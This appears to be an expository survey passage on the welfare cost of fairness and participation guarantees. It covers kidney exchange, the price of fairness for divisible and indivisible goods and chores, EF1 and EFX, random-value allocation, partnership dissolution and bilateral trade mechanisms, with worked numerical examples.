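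Researchers have built the guarantee into models of such programs. *The Operational Impact of Registry size, Cycle length, and Blood Type Distribution* (2020) requires that each national registry get at least its stand-alone number of transplants, both in every matching round and in total over time. A single round can always meet this requirement, because each registry can carry out its own best exchanges. For two-way exchanges, *The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs* (2024) considers the stronger requirement that no group of countries would want to break away. Whenever an allocation meets this requirement, at least one that does so also reaches the maximum number of transplants. Other recent mechanisms are *rejection-proof*, meaning that no hospital or country could get more of its own patients transplanted by turning down an exchange the program proposes.

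### Priority for hard-to-match patients

A clearinghouse that maximizes transplants tends to pass over highly sensitized patients. A program can promise them priority, which is a guarantee to a group of patients rather than to each hospital. Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm (2014) studied the strictest form of this priority in *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange*. It matches as many highly sensitized patients as possible and only then maximizes the total number of transplants.

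In a large random pool of the kind Ashlagi and Roth use, the loss is at most 2/33 of all transplants, a welfare ratio of 1.065. With US blood types, it is about 1.5 percent. As with the guarantee to hospitals, the loss comes from O-AB pairs, which the efficient allocation leaves out. *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* (McElfresh and Dickerson, 2017) adds altruistic donors to the model. Including them never raises the maximum loss, and the loss disappears once there is more than one altruistic donor for every eight pairs.

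Outside that model, the loss can be very large. If rings can include up to L pairs, priority can eliminate (L − 2)/L of transplants, or one third when L is 3. If chains can include up to R transplants, it can eliminate (R − 1)/R of transplants. Suppose an altruistic donor could either start a chain of 20 transplants or give to one highly sensitized patient whose own donor matches nobody. Priority requires the single transplant, which loses 95 percent of the total. Promising highly sensitized patients only a small fraction of the transplants they could have had does not improve these worst cases.

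Dickerson and colleagues measured the loss on 73 matching runs of the US national program between 2010 and 2013, in which about 60 percent of patients were highly sensitized. Strict priority reduced the number of matches by 4.1 percent on average and by a third in the worst run. About half of the runs lost nothing when measured by the program's own weights. The average loss was nearly three times the 1.5 percent that the dense random model implies for the US. The model may also understate the loss from the guarantee to hospitals.

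Most proposed matches never lead to a transplant, because of illness or a failed final test. These failures increase the number of expected transplants lost by giving priority to highly sensitized patients, since reaching them often takes a longer ring or chain, which is more likely to fail. When Dickerson and colleagues allowed the chance of failure to vary widely between matches, some runs lost nearly all of their expected transplants.

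McElfresh and Dickerson propose a rule that caps the loss by giving priority to highly sensitized patients only while the difference between their total and everyone else's stays within a chosen limit. Otherwise, it maximizes the overall total. With two groups of patients, the loss cannot exceed twice that limit. In tests on 314 US exchanges from 2010 to 2016, with the limit set at 10 percent of the maximum total, the loss stayed within the guaranteed 20 percent. In the worst cases with a high chance of failure, however, the rule gave highly sensitized patients no transplants.

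## What does it cost to guarantee everyone a fair share?

A hospital in a kidney exchange has a default, the transplants it could arrange alone. Heirs dividing an estate would each get nothing without the division, so individual rationality allows any division, even one that gives everything to a single heir. The heirs want a *fair share*, a claim on the common pool whose size depends on how many people share it or on what the others receive. Unlike the default, a fair share may be impossible to deliver, as when two people want the same painting and one of them must go without.

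The worst-case loss from such a promise is called the *price of fairness*. Celine, Dzulfikar and Koswara (2024), in *Egalitarian Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods*, credit two groups with introducing it independently. Bertsimas and colleagues introduced it in 2011 for divisible resources, and Caragiannis and three co-authors in 2012 for both goods and chores, divisible or not. Bertsimas and colleagues were motivated by US air traffic. Delays cost US airlines about $10 billion in the year to September 2008, and researchers had worked out schedules that would reduce that total. Most of these schedules went unused, apparently because some airlines would have been worse off.

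In all of this work the planner knows everyone's utilities, so the loss comes from fairness alone and not from private information.

### Five meanings of fair

An allocation among n people is *proportional* if each person receives at least 1/n of what the whole pool is worth to them. It is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle. When values add up across items and nothing is left over, an envy-free allocation is also proportional, because each person values their own bundle at least as much as the average bundle, which is worth 1/n of the pool to them.

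Neither condition can always be met with indivisible items, so researchers often use a weaker one, *envy-freeness up to one good* (EF1). Under EF1, Carla may envy David only if removing some single item from his bundle would end the envy. An EF1 allocation always exists, and the *round-robin* procedure, in which people take turns picking their favorite remaining item, produces one. Carla likes each of her picks at least as much as David's next pick, so she can envy him only because of an item he took before her first turn.

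*Max-min fairness* selects the allocation that makes the smallest utility as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on, with each person's utility measured as a fraction of the most that person could get. *Proportional fairness* selects an allocation such that switching to any other allocation would make people's percentage changes in utility add up to zero or less. If the set of achievable utilities is convex, as it is when the planner can use lotteries, this is the allocation with the largest product of utilities.

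Proportional fairness and max-min fairness both guarantee everyone a fair share in the convex case. If everyone's maximum utility is 1, giving one person everything raises that person's utility from u to 1 and reduces everyone else's by 100 percent. Proportional fairness requires the sum of these proportional changes, (1 − u)/u − (n − 1), to be at most zero, so u is at least 1/n. Max-min fairness also guarantees at least 1/n, because a lottery that gives each person an equal chance of receiving everything gives everyone 1/n.

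### Resources that can be divided

Bertsimas and colleagues prove that, if everyone has the same maximum utility and the achievable utilities form a convex set, the share of welfare lost is at most

1 − (2√n − 1)/n under proportional fairness, and 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² under max-min fairness.

| People | Largest loss, proportional fairness | As a ratio | Largest loss, max-min fairness | As a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
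| 2 | 8.6% | 1.09 | 11.1% | 1.13 |
| 4 | 25% | 1.33 | 36% | 1.56 |
| 10 | 46.8% | 1.88 | 66.9% | 3.03 |
| 100 | 81% | 5.26 | 96.1% | 25.5 |

A small communication network reaches the max-min bound. Three links in a row can each carry one unit of traffic. Three short flows use one link each, two long flows use all three links, and a flow's utility is its rate. The most efficient plan gives every short flow a rate of 1 and the long flows nothing, for a total of 3. Max-min fairness gives all five flows 1/3, for a total of 5/3. The loss is 44.4 percent, which equals the bound for five people.

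Proportional fairness accounts for a long flow using three times as much capacity as a short one. It gives each short flow 0.6 and each long flow 0.2, for a total of 2.2. A fair share of one fifth guarantees each flow at least 0.2, so no allocation that respects it has a higher total. The fair share therefore reduces the total by a factor of 1.36 in this network, and the rest of the max-min loss comes from requiring equality beyond the fair share.

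To prove the max-min bound, let φ be the highest utility that everyone can have at once. Because the set of achievable utilities is convex, there are nonnegative weights, summing to 1, for which the weighted sum of utilities is at most φ in every allocation. No weight exceeds φ, since each person could have a utility of 1 if the others got nothing. In any allocation, the weighted shortfalls from 1 add up to at least 1 − φ, so the unweighted shortfalls add up to at least (1 − φ)/φ. The best total is therefore at most n − (1 − φ)/φ, while max-min fairness gives a total of at least nφ. The ratio of these two bounds is largest when φ = 2/(n + 1), and φ is 1/3 in the network with five flows.

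For proportional fairness, the loss grows only like the square root of n. Let p be the utilities it selects and u those of any other allocation. By definition, the sum of u/p over all people is at most n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the total of u is at most the sum of u/p times the sum of u·p, and so at most n times the total of p. Since the total of p is at least 1, the total of u is at most √n times the total of p. The sharper bound of Bertsimas and colleagues is about half that when n is large.

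They show that their proportional bound is attained when n is a perfect square. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* gives the exact value for every n, which lowers the bound on the loss for two people from 8.6 to 6.7 percent. The 6.7 percent loss occurs when Carla values only a field that can be split, at 1, and David values the field at 0.73 and a barn at 0.27. The efficient plan gives Carla the field and David the barn, for a total of 1.27. To give David half of his total value, the planner must give him about a third of the field, which lowers the total to 1.18. The correction is much smaller for larger groups, lowering the bound for ten people only from 46.8 to 46.7 percent.

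These results rely on convexity. Suppose a planner can either give a whole resource to one of two people, who then has a utility of 1, or split it, which leaves each with 0.05. Without lotteries, both rules choose the split, and the ratio of the highest possible total utility to theirs is 10. This ratio grows without limit as the payoff from splitting approaches zero. Tossing a coin for the whole resource gives each person an expected utility of one half and keeps total utility at 1, but the loser still ends up with nothing.

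For divisible goods with additive values, the proportionally fair allocation is also envy-free. If Carla's value for an item in David's bundle, divided by her total utility, exceeded his value for it divided by his, then giving her a small amount of it would raise the product of their utilities, which the allocation already maximizes. Adding up the items in David's bundle, Carla's value for it divided by her utility is therefore at most David's value for it divided by his, which is 1, so she values his bundle no more than her own. The worst-case welfare loss from requiring proportionality or envy-freeness is thus at most that from requiring proportional fairness, and their worst-case ratios also grow no faster than √n.

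### Items that cannot be divided

Guaranteeing everyone a fair share can reduce social welfare far more when items can't be divided. Suppose Carla and David split three items, and each values the full set at 1.

| | Painting | Piano | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 |
| David | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The efficient allocation gives Carla the painting and the piano and David the car, for a total welfare of 1.49, but leaves David 0.01 short of a half. A proportional allocation must give Carla the painting, because she cannot reach a half without it. David then needs both other items to reach a half, which reduces total welfare to 1.02, a loss of nearly a third.

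As the small differences shrink, the ratio approaches 3/2, which is the limit for two people. For n people, the limit is n − 1 + 1/n, or 9.1 for ten people. If the efficient allocation is not proportional, somebody gets less than 1/n and nobody gets more than 1, so the total is below n − 1 + 1/n. Any proportional allocation has a total of at least 1, so the ratio is also below n − 1 + 1/n. *Fairly Allocating Contiguous Blocks of Indivisible Items* (2017) shows that no smaller limit holds when the items lie in a line and each person must receive a connected block.

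In the same setting, the price of envy-freeness is much lower than the price of proportionality, at about √n/2, or between 1.5 and 2.6 for ten people. It is lower because each price covers only the problems in which its guarantee can be met, and many of the problems where proportionality loses the most welfare have no envy-free allocation. In any single problem that does have one, envy-freeness loses at least as much welfare as proportionality, because every envy-free allocation is also proportional.

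EF1 avoids this difficulty because it can be satisfied in every problem. Requiring it does not reduce welfare in the example above. Carla's bundle without the painting is worth only 0.02 to David, so the efficient plan already satisfies EF1.

The standard hard case for EF1 has a few specialists and many generalists. Suppose there are nine people and nine items. Three specialists each value a different set of three items at 1/3 apiece and everything else at zero. The six generalists value every item at 1/9. Total value is highest, at 3, when each specialist gets the three items they value. Under EF1, every generalist must get an item. If one had none, someone else would hold at least two, and the generalist would still envy that person after one was removed. The best EF1 allocation therefore gives six items to generalists, worth 6/9 in total, and three to specialists, worth 1 in total. The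 highest possible total is 1.8 times the resulting 5/3.

With n people, the same construction has √n specialists and a ratio of n/(2√n − 1), which is 5.3 for a hundred people. This is the inverse of the formula for proportional fairness, because in both cases the rule moves resources from a few people who use them very well to many who each use them a little.

Barman, Bhaskar and Shah (2020), in *Optimal Bounds on the Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods*, proved that the price of EF1 grows no faster than √n, closing a gap between earlier bounds of order √n and n. They found the same rate for guaranteeing each person half their *maximin share*, which is the value of the worst bundle when that person divides the items into n bundles as evenly as possible. Kyropoulou and Voudouris (2025), in *The Price of EF1 for Few Agents with Additive Ternary Valuations*, use the specialists and generalists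 to show that the price still grows like √n even when each person sorts items into only three levels of value, one of them zero.

For small groups the loss is modest. Kyropoulou and Voudouris report that the price of EF1 for two people is exactly 8/7, or about 1.14. For example, suppose Carla values three items at 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and David values them at 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32. The efficient plan gives David only the last item, for a total of 1.32. David envies Carla even if he ignores one of her items, because he values the other at 0.34 and his own at 0.32. Giving him that other item lowers the total to 1.16, a ratio of 1.138. The ratio approaches 8/7 as David's three values become equal. With three levels of value, Kyropoulou and Voudouris prove that the price is 12/11 for two people and between 1.2 and about 1.26 for three.

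A planner who doesn't know people's values can still cap the number of items each person may receive, as a university does when it limits how many funded doctoral students a professor can supervise. Lam, Li and Sun (2025), in *The (Exact) Price of Cardinality for Indivisible Goods*, prove that with m items and a cap of k the worst-case ratio is at most

½ · [1 + √(1 + (m − 1)/k)].

With 50 items, this is 2.14 for a cap of 5, 1.71 for a cap of 10 and 1.36 for a cap of 25. The formula does not depend on the number of people, though there must be enough of them to take all the items.

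### Why the scale of utility matters

Nearly all the bounds above assume that everyone values the whole pool equally, usually at 1. Suppose ten people share ten items, and one person values each item at 100 while the other nine value each at 1. The efficient plan gives that one person everything, for a total of 1,000. EF1 requires giving each person one item, for a total of 109, so the ratio is 9.2. The ratio approaches 10 as the first person's values rise.

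If we now rescale utilities so that each person's total is 1, all ten people value every item at 0.1. Every allocation then has a total utility of 1, so the ratio is 1. Rescaling changes which allocations count as efficient but not which are fair, because EF1 compares bundles using only one person's utilities at a time.

Without scaling, the price of EF1 grows in proportion to n. The example shows that it grows at least that fast, and an argument that Celine and colleagues use for a different measure of welfare implies that it grows no faster. Starting from any allocation, they find a round-robin order that leaves each person with at least 1/(2n − 1) of the value they had. The argument doesn't rely on scaling, and applying it to the efficient allocation shows that the price is at most 2n − 1.

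The same thing happens with divisible resources. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* shows that when people's maximum utilities differ, the worst-case ratio is of order n for both proportional and max-min fairness. The 2011 bounds allowed order n² for max-min fairness. The loss is greatest when one person could gain a great deal and everyone else very little.

The relevant bound depends on what the utilities measure. If people express their preferences by spreading 100 points over the items, everyone's utilities have the same total and the √n bounds apply. If utilities measure years of life gained from a transplant, minutes of delay, or money, rescaling them to equal totals would discard real differences between people. Without rescaling, the loss can be of order n.

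The price of EF1 also depends on how welfare is measured. If welfare is the product of utilities, called *Nash welfare*, the price is 1, according to *The Price of Equity with Binary Valuations and Few Agent Types* (2023). The allocation with the largest product is already EF1, and it stays the same if one person's utilities are multiplied by a constant. If welfare is the utility of the worst-off person, Celine and colleagues find that the price is between n − 1 and 2n − 1, even when everyone's utilities add up to the same total. The worst-off person may get so little from each item that only a very large bundle would help, and EF1 makes that person share the items with others who want them too.

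### Removing any item instead of one

Under EF1, the item removed from David's bundle can be the one Carla values most. A stricter condition, *envy-freeness up to any good* or EFX, requires that removing any item Carla values would end her envy. Nobody knows whether an EFX allocation always exists. One does exist when there are at most three more items than people, and Lim, Neoh and Teh (2026), in *The Cost of EFX*, work out the price of EFX for that case without scaling each person's total value to the same number.

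With n people and n items, the price approaches n, as in the example of the enthusiast. With ten people and 13 items, it is between 6.5 and 13. The price is again high when one person values everything much more than the others do, because EFX keeps that person from holding more than about two items.

For Nash welfare, by contrast, Lim and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most 1 + c/n when n people share n + c items. This bound is 1.3 for ten people and 13 items, and it tends to 1 as the group grows if c stays fixed. Nash welfare is zero if anyone gets nothing, so the allocation that maximizes it already spreads the items out.

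### Chores, and chores mixed with goods

When the items are chores, the ratio becomes the total burden of the best fair allocation divided by the lowest possible total burden. EF1 lets an envious person set aside one of their own chores before comparing. Teh (2026) reports in *Weighted Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna* that the price of EF1 for chores is 5/4 for two people and has no upper limit for three or more.

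A third person makes so much difference because someone may be left with nothing to do. Suppose there are two errands and a repair. Each errand costs the first person 0.01, and the repair costs them 0.98. For each of the other two people, an errand costs 0.5 and the repair costs nothing. The cheapest plan gives the first person both errands and one of the others the repair, for a total cost of 0.02. But the remaining person is then idle, and the first person would envy them even if we ignored one of the errands. Someone else must therefore take an errand, which raises the total to 0.51, more than 25 times as much. With only two people, the cheapest plan would be fair, because the other person would be doing the repair, which costs the first person far more than both errands.

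When goods and chores are mixed, the price is unbounded even for two people. Teh's construction has k + 1 ordinary goods, k chores and one special good. Person 1 values each ordinary good at 2/3, each chore at −2/3 and the special good at 1/3. Person 2 values them at 1/3, −1/3 and 2/3. Both value the whole collection at 1, and they agree on which items are goods and which are chores.

Person 1 cares twice as much about the ordinary items, so the efficient plan gives person 1 all the ordinary goods and person 2 all the chores and the special good. The total is (k + 4)/3. The best total under EF1 is 5/3 for every k. In the efficient plan, removing one item narrows the gap person 2 sees between the bundles by at most 1/3, while each additional chore widens it. EF1 therefore requires giving nearly all the chores to person 1, who minds them more. The ratio of the efficient total to the best EF1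 total is (k + 4)/5.

With k = 11, for example, the efficient plan gives person 1 a utility of 8 and person 2 a utility of −3, for a total of 5. The best EF1 allocation gives them 4/3 and 1/3, for a total of 5/3.

Most of this loss comes from individual rationality, the guarantee that nobody ends up below zero, rather than from fairness. Person 2 would be better off with no items than under the efficient plan. If individual rationality were the only guarantee, the best total would be 2, reached by giving person 1 all the ordinary goods and nine of the chores. Individual rationality therefore lowers the total from 5 to 2, and EF1 lowers it further to 5/3. When all the items are goods, nobody can fall below zero, so individual rationality causes no loss and the whole loss comes from fairness.

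### Random values

The worst cases depend on particular patterns, such as a few specialists among many generalists. When values are random and there are many items, the efficient allocation tends to be fair without any adjustment.

Suppose each of ten people's values for each item is drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 1, and each item goes to whoever values it most. A person values the items they win at 10/11 on average, or about 0.91, because each is the highest of ten draws. They value the items others win at exactly half that on average, so they will envy another person only if that person wins about twice as many items. With 1,000 items, each person wins about 100, typically give or take 10, so envy almost never arises. With 20 items, each person has a 12 percent chance of winning nothing, and fairness requires changes to the allocation.

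Glazner and Leshem (2026), in *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*, prove a general version of this for the allocation that makes the smallest utility as large as possible. With a fixed number of people and a growing number of items, the share of welfare lost tends to zero for any continuous distribution of values with a finite mean and variance. Their proof gives each item to the person who values it most. Who that is doesn't depend on how much they value it, so people's totals even out as items accumulate.

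Their other result concerns groups that grow with the number of items, so that each person can expect only a few. The loss still tends to zero if the distribution has an upper limit or a sufficiently light tail, as the exponential distribution does.

The simplest case has one item per person. We link each person to the items they value above some threshold. If everyone can be paired with a different item they are linked to, then everyone can get an item worth at least the threshold to them. In a large group of n people, such a pairing appears once each person has about ln n links, which is about when nobody is left without a link. With 100 people and 100 items, everyone can therefore get one of their top five or so items.

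How much welfare max-min fairness preserves depends on how far a person's fifth-best item falls below their best. With 100 people and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula for the smallest utility implies that max-min fairness keeps at least about 96 percent of the best total. For exponential values, the guarantee is only about 59 percent with 100 people and 78 percent with a million. The actual shares may be higher, because these bounds are calculated as if everyone got only the minimum.

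The proof does not cover heavy tails in this case, and there is good reason to expect a loss that persists as the group grows. If there are as many items as people, about 37 percent of people have no item that they value more than everyone else does, so they must be given items that someone else values more. Under an exponential distribution, the runner-up's value for an item is on average 1 below the top value, which hardly matters once top values are large. Under a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the runner-up's value averages only half the top value, however large the group. Heavy tails kept the welfare ratio low in the recommender system by making a disappointing default likely, but in fair division they increase the welfare lost when an item goes to someone other than the person who values it most.

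### A benchmark of simple procedures

Mascioli, Goyal and Chakraborty (2026), in *FAIRFORMER*, tested procedures that produce EF1 allocations on 10,000 random problems. Each problem had 10 to 60 people and at least as many items as people, with a maximum of 60 items. The researchers drew each person's value for each item independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and did not scale the values to give everyone the same total.

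| Procedure | Average share of the best total welfare | Range across problem sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, then repair | 95.6–95.9% | 90.5–98.8% |
| Each item to whoever values it most, then repair | 93.6% | 89.6–98.1% |
| Round-robin | 92.3% | 87.6–94.7% |
| Envy-cycle elimination | 79.0% | 51.4–89.5% |

The repair step finds pairs of people for whom the allocation violates EF1 and moves an item from the envied person to the envious one, choosing the item that most raises the product of their utilities. Mascioli and colleagues trained the neural network to maximize Nash welfare, and its allocation goes through the same repair.

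The best EF1 allocation is at least as good as any that a procedure finds, so the typical-case ratio here is at most about 1.05. With 60 people, 60 items and unscaled values, the worst-case ratio can approach 60.

Much of the simpler procedures' shortfall therefore comes from the procedures themselves, not from fairness. With ten people and ten items, the first person in a round-robin picks the best of ten items, worth 0.91 on average, while the last takes the one left, worth 0.5 on average. The average across all ten is 0.80, which is 88 percent of the 0.91 an unconstrained planner achieves and close to the bottom of the range for round-robin in the table. *Envy-cycle elimination* gives the next item on the list to somebody whom nobody envies, and has people swap bundles when their envy forms a circle. The choice of recipient does not depend on who values the item most, which explains the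 procedure's low total.

Mascioli and colleagues also tested values drawn from a Pareto distribution and values correlated across people, but for these they report only Nash welfare. With ten people and 20 items, round-robin reached 87.6 percent of the maximum Nash welfare under the Pareto distribution and 93.5 percent with correlated values. Some EF1 allocation always achieves the maximum, so all of this shortfall comes from round-robin.

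All of these values are simulated. Measurements on real allocations, such as those of priority rules in US kidney exchange, are rare. Hasankhani and Khademi (2022) modeled the US heart transplant system and, according to *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, found a smaller welfare loss under proportional fairness than under max-min fairness, as the theory predicts. Bertsimas and colleagues did not publish a measured loss for air traffic in 2011, writing that they were still evaluating fair schedules on real instances.

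## Does it matter who owns what at the start, and whether money can change hands?

The heirs in the last section divided an estate without paying one another. If they could pay and everyone knew what each item was worth to everyone else, guaranteeing that nobody ends up worse off would not reduce welfare, whoever owned the items at the start. When people's values are private, initial ownership matters, and dividing it evenly can remove the welfare loss.

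### Payments when everyone's values are known

As Ana and Ben's case showed, if values are known, payments can make a deal benefit everyone exactly when it raises social welfare. Who owns what at the start then affects only who pays whom.

An example from *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* has three people and two items. Total welfare is highest, at 17, when the second person has both items.

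| | First item | Second item | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 2 | 17 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 |

Without payments, the best total under the guarantee depends on who starts with what.

| Owners at the start | Best total without payments | Welfare ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Person 2 has both | 17 | 1 |
| Person 1 has the first, person 3 the second | 11 | 1.5 |
| Person 1 has both | 8 | 2.1 |
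| Person 1 has the first, person 2 the second | 7 | 2.4 |

In the last row, person 1 would lose 5 by giving up the first item, so no items change hands, although a lottery over who gets both items could raise the expected total to 11.4. Person 2 would gain 15 from the first item, so if payments are allowed, person 2 can pay person 1 anything between 5 and 15 for it. The total then reaches 17 from every starting point.

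Any sequence of deals that each benefit all their participants ends at the optimum, because every such deal raises the total value and there are finitely many allocations. Some of the deals may have to be large, however. Suppose a seller values two items at 2 and 3 separately but at 7 together, and a buyer values them at 3 each and 8 together. Selling one item costs the seller 4 or 5 and gains the buyer only 3, so they can trade only if the seller sells both items at once. If each person's values simply add up across items, trades of one item at a time are enough.

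The *Coase theorem* is the idea that bargaining reaches an efficient outcome no matter who holds the rights at the start. It can fail when values are private, and the starting point then affects the outcome. McKelvey and Page find in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* that the most efficient voluntary mechanism always favors the status quo when private gains and losses are uniformly distributed.

### Dissolving a partnership

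Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility theorem concerns an object with a single owner. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, study partners who each own a share of one asset, such as a family house. Each partner privately knows what the whole asset is worth to them, and these values are independent draws from one distribution. An efficient mechanism gives the asset to whoever values it most, with payments that sum to zero. Each partner, knowing their own value, is guaranteed an expected payoff of at least their share times that value, which is what keeping the share would be worth to them.

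Suppose two partners have values that are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An efficient mechanism gives the asset to the partner who values it more, so a partner with value v gets it with probability v. As in bilateral trade, partners will report their values honestly only if their expected payoff rises with v at a rate equal to that probability. The payoff from keeping a share r rises with v at rate r. The gain from taking part therefore falls with v until v reaches r, then rises. The partner who gains least, called the *worst-off type*, is the one whose value equals their share. On average, this partner neither buys nor sells.

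The worst-off type must receive at least r × r = r². Adding the rise from r to v, a partner with value v must expect at least

r² + (v² − r²)/2 = (v² + r²)/2,

which averages 1/6 + r²/2 over all values. Two partners together therefore need 1/3 plus half the sum of their squared shares. The asset is worth the higher of two values, which averages 2/3. An efficient, voluntary and budget-balanced mechanism thus exists exactly when

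r₁² + r₂² ≤ 2/3.

Because the shares sum to 1, each must lie between about 0.21 and 0.79.

| Shares | What the partners must expect together | Money left over or missing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.583 | 0.083 left over |
| 79% and 21% | 0.667 | none |
| 90% and 10% | 0.743 | 0.077 missing |
| 100% and 0% | 0.833 | 0.167 missing |

The possible gains from trade are 1/6 in every row because keeping the initial shares yields 1/2 on average, however the partners split the asset. The split only changes how much the partners can demand.

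A sole owner can only sell, so they may get a higher price by overstating their value, while the other person can only buy and may get a lower price by understating theirs. A half-owner might end up buying or selling. Overstating would raise the price if they sold, but it could also make them buy at too high a price. The temptations to overstate and understate partly cancel, so less compensation is needed to make honesty worthwhile.

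A simple auction uses this. Both partners submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder takes the asset and pays the other half the average of the two bids. For equal shares and uniform values, the formula of Cramton and colleagues gives an equilibrium in which each partner bids 2v/3 + 1/6. Both follow the same rule, so the partner with the higher value always wins. In the earlier haggling game, a seller with cost 0.4 and a buyer with value 0.6 missed a worthwhile sale. Two half-owners with the same values bid 0.433 and 0.567, and the higher bidder pays 0.25. The higher bidder ends with 0.35 and the other with 0.25, while their half-shares were worth 0.30 and 0.20 to them.

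This auction treats partners as equals, so a large shareholder may refuse to join. With two partners whose values are uniformly distributed, it works as long as neither holds more than 57.7 percent. Cramton and colleagues also construct a bidding game that first compensates larger shareholders with fixed payments. This game works whenever any mechanism does.

Whatever the distribution of the partners' values, a partnership can be dissolved efficiently if the partners hold equal shares, but not if one of them owns everything. Having more partners makes this easier. With uniformly distributed values, the largest share one partner can hold that still allows efficient dissolution rises from 79 percent with two partners to 82 percent with 20 and 88 percent with 200.

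The timing of ownership can matter too. The US Federal Communications Commission planned to allocate cellular-telephone licenses by lottery. Before the draw, each of n applicants in effect owned a 1/n share of a license, and Cramton and colleagues point out that the applicants could have formed a cartel and held such an auction among themselves. Once the draw gives a license to one owner, no voluntary, self-financing resale mechanism can always get it to the person who values it most.

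### Defaults that match the efficient outcome

Equal shares suit partners who are equally likely to value the asset most. Segal and Whinston (2011), in *A simple status quo that ensures participation (with application to efficient bargaining)*, generalize this to other decisions. They show that when people's private information is independent, everyone is willing to take part if the default is a lottery with the same distribution of outcomes as the mechanism.

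For private values, this follows from incentive compatibility. Anyone could ignore their true value and report a random draw from the distribution it came from, which would give them the same lottery over outcomes as the default. Because all payments sum to zero, the designer can add fixed payments that make each person's average payment zero. Random reporting is then worth as much as the default, and honest reporting is at least as good.

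If total surplus is convex in the decision, a fixed default equal to the average efficient outcome also permits efficiency. For example, suppose one partner's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the other's is uniform between 0 and 2. The first partner has the higher value a quarter of the time, so starting shares of one quarter for the first and three quarters for the second permit an efficient dissolution.

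The result also applies to the village drain that cost 0.2 per head. With no drain as the default, a large village almost never builds it. If the default is instead to build it as often as in the first best, with everyone paying an equal share, the efficient mechanism meets the guarantee. But this guarantee protects people less, because it only ensures that a villager who has no use for the drain loses no more than about 0.2.

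The results for partnerships depend on each partner knowing what the asset is worth to them. Moldovanu's *How to Dissolve a Partnership* surveys cases in which one partner's information also affects the asset's value to the others. Differences in information play a major role in these cases, whereas unequal shares are the main obstacle when values are private.

### When the shares are too unequal

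A partnership can still guarantee a fraction of optimal welfare when ownership shares are too unequal for the first best. *(Almost) Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (2016) shows how to convert any bilateral-trade mechanism in which honesty is a dominant strategy, participation is voluntary and the budget balances into a partnership mechanism. The new mechanism guarantees the same fraction of optimal welfare as the original, whatever the ownership shares and the distributions of values. The paper used this conversion to guarantee 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent. The conversion also applies to the 73.8 percent guarantee that Lin and colleagues later proved for fixed prices.

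These mechanisms rely on knowing the distributions of values. *Reallocation Mechanisms* (2014) proves that without that knowledge, no deterministic mechanism of this kind can guarantee more than 1 − r of optimal welfare, where r is the largest share and is at least one half. If one partner owns 79 percent, the limit is 21 percent. But a designer who knew that both partners' values were uniformly distributed could achieve optimal welfare with Bayesian incentives.

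### When only one side affects the other

A steel mill's smoke can harm a nearby laundry, but nothing the laundry does affects the mill. *Bargaining Mechanisms for One-Way Games* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and Van Hentenryck, 2015) studies such cases, where player A's payoff depends only on A's own action and player B's depends on both. By default, A chooses the action with the highest payoff for A. If B cannot pay A to choose differently, the loss in total welfare can be arbitrarily large.

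In one of their examples, the default is worth 100 to A and nothing to B. The alternative is worth x to B and an amount to A that only A knows, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. If x is 1,000, switching to the alternative would raise the expected total value from 100 to 1,050, but A never switches without payment.

Payments cannot always restore the first best. A's choice between the two actions is equivalent to a seller's choice between keeping an object and selling it, so the impossibility theorem for bilateral trade applies. Abeliuk and colleagues therefore let B name an action and make one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Letting B commit to a series of offers would not improve on this.

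In the example, B offers x/2, up to a maximum of 100. Abeliuk and colleagues calculate that the ratio of optimal to achieved welfare is at most 1.21. However, they use 50 as A's average value for the alternative whenever A accepts, although A accepts only when that value is relatively high. With A's actual average, the ratio never exceeds about 1.10.

Their general result is a pair of price-of-anarchy bounds. A rule that picks the outcome with the highest payoff for either player achieves at least half the optimal welfare, because the optimum is at most the sum of the two players' best payoffs. Unlike the single offer, this rule may leave A worse off than the default. If B offers a fraction γ of its gain, the ratio of optimal to achieved welfare is at most 1 + γ when A accepts and 1 + 1/γ when A refuses.

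To combine these figures, Abeliuk and colleagues assume that A's loss from switching lies between 0 and B's gain, with probability z^β of being below a fraction z of that gain, where β is between 0 and 1. B's best offer is then β/(β + 1) of the gain. When β = 1, the loss is uniformly distributed, so B offers half the gain and A accepts half the time. The bound is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 3 = 2.25.

Abeliuk and colleagues describe the rise from 2 to 2.25 as the cost of enforcing individual rationality. Both figures are upper bounds on a ratio to the social optimum, so dividing one by the other does not give a welfare ratio. The appropriate figure without the guarantee is 1 instead of 2, because the expected-externality mechanism reaches the first best when nobody can refuse to take part. When x is 100 in their example, A's loss is uniform, as the bound assumes, but the actual ratio is 1.09, far below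 2.25.

### Balancing the budget over time

A platform that arranges many trades could make money on some and spend it on others. *No-Regret Learning in Bilateral Trade via Global Budget Balance* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) studies a platform that meets a new buyer and seller in each round, knows nothing about their values, and offers each a price. Either can refuse, so the guarantee to each person still holds.

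If the platform may never lose money on a trade, no algorithm can guarantee more than half the gains of the best fixed price when traders' values can follow any sequence. If it only has to avoid losing money in total, its average shortfall per round against the best fixed price tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. Over T rounds, the total shortfall grows roughly like √T if the platform learns both values after each round, and at most roughly like T^(3/4) if it learns only whether a trade took place. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the average shortfall over a million rounds would be about 0.001 per round in the first case and at most about 0.03 in the second, where a single trade can gain at most 1.

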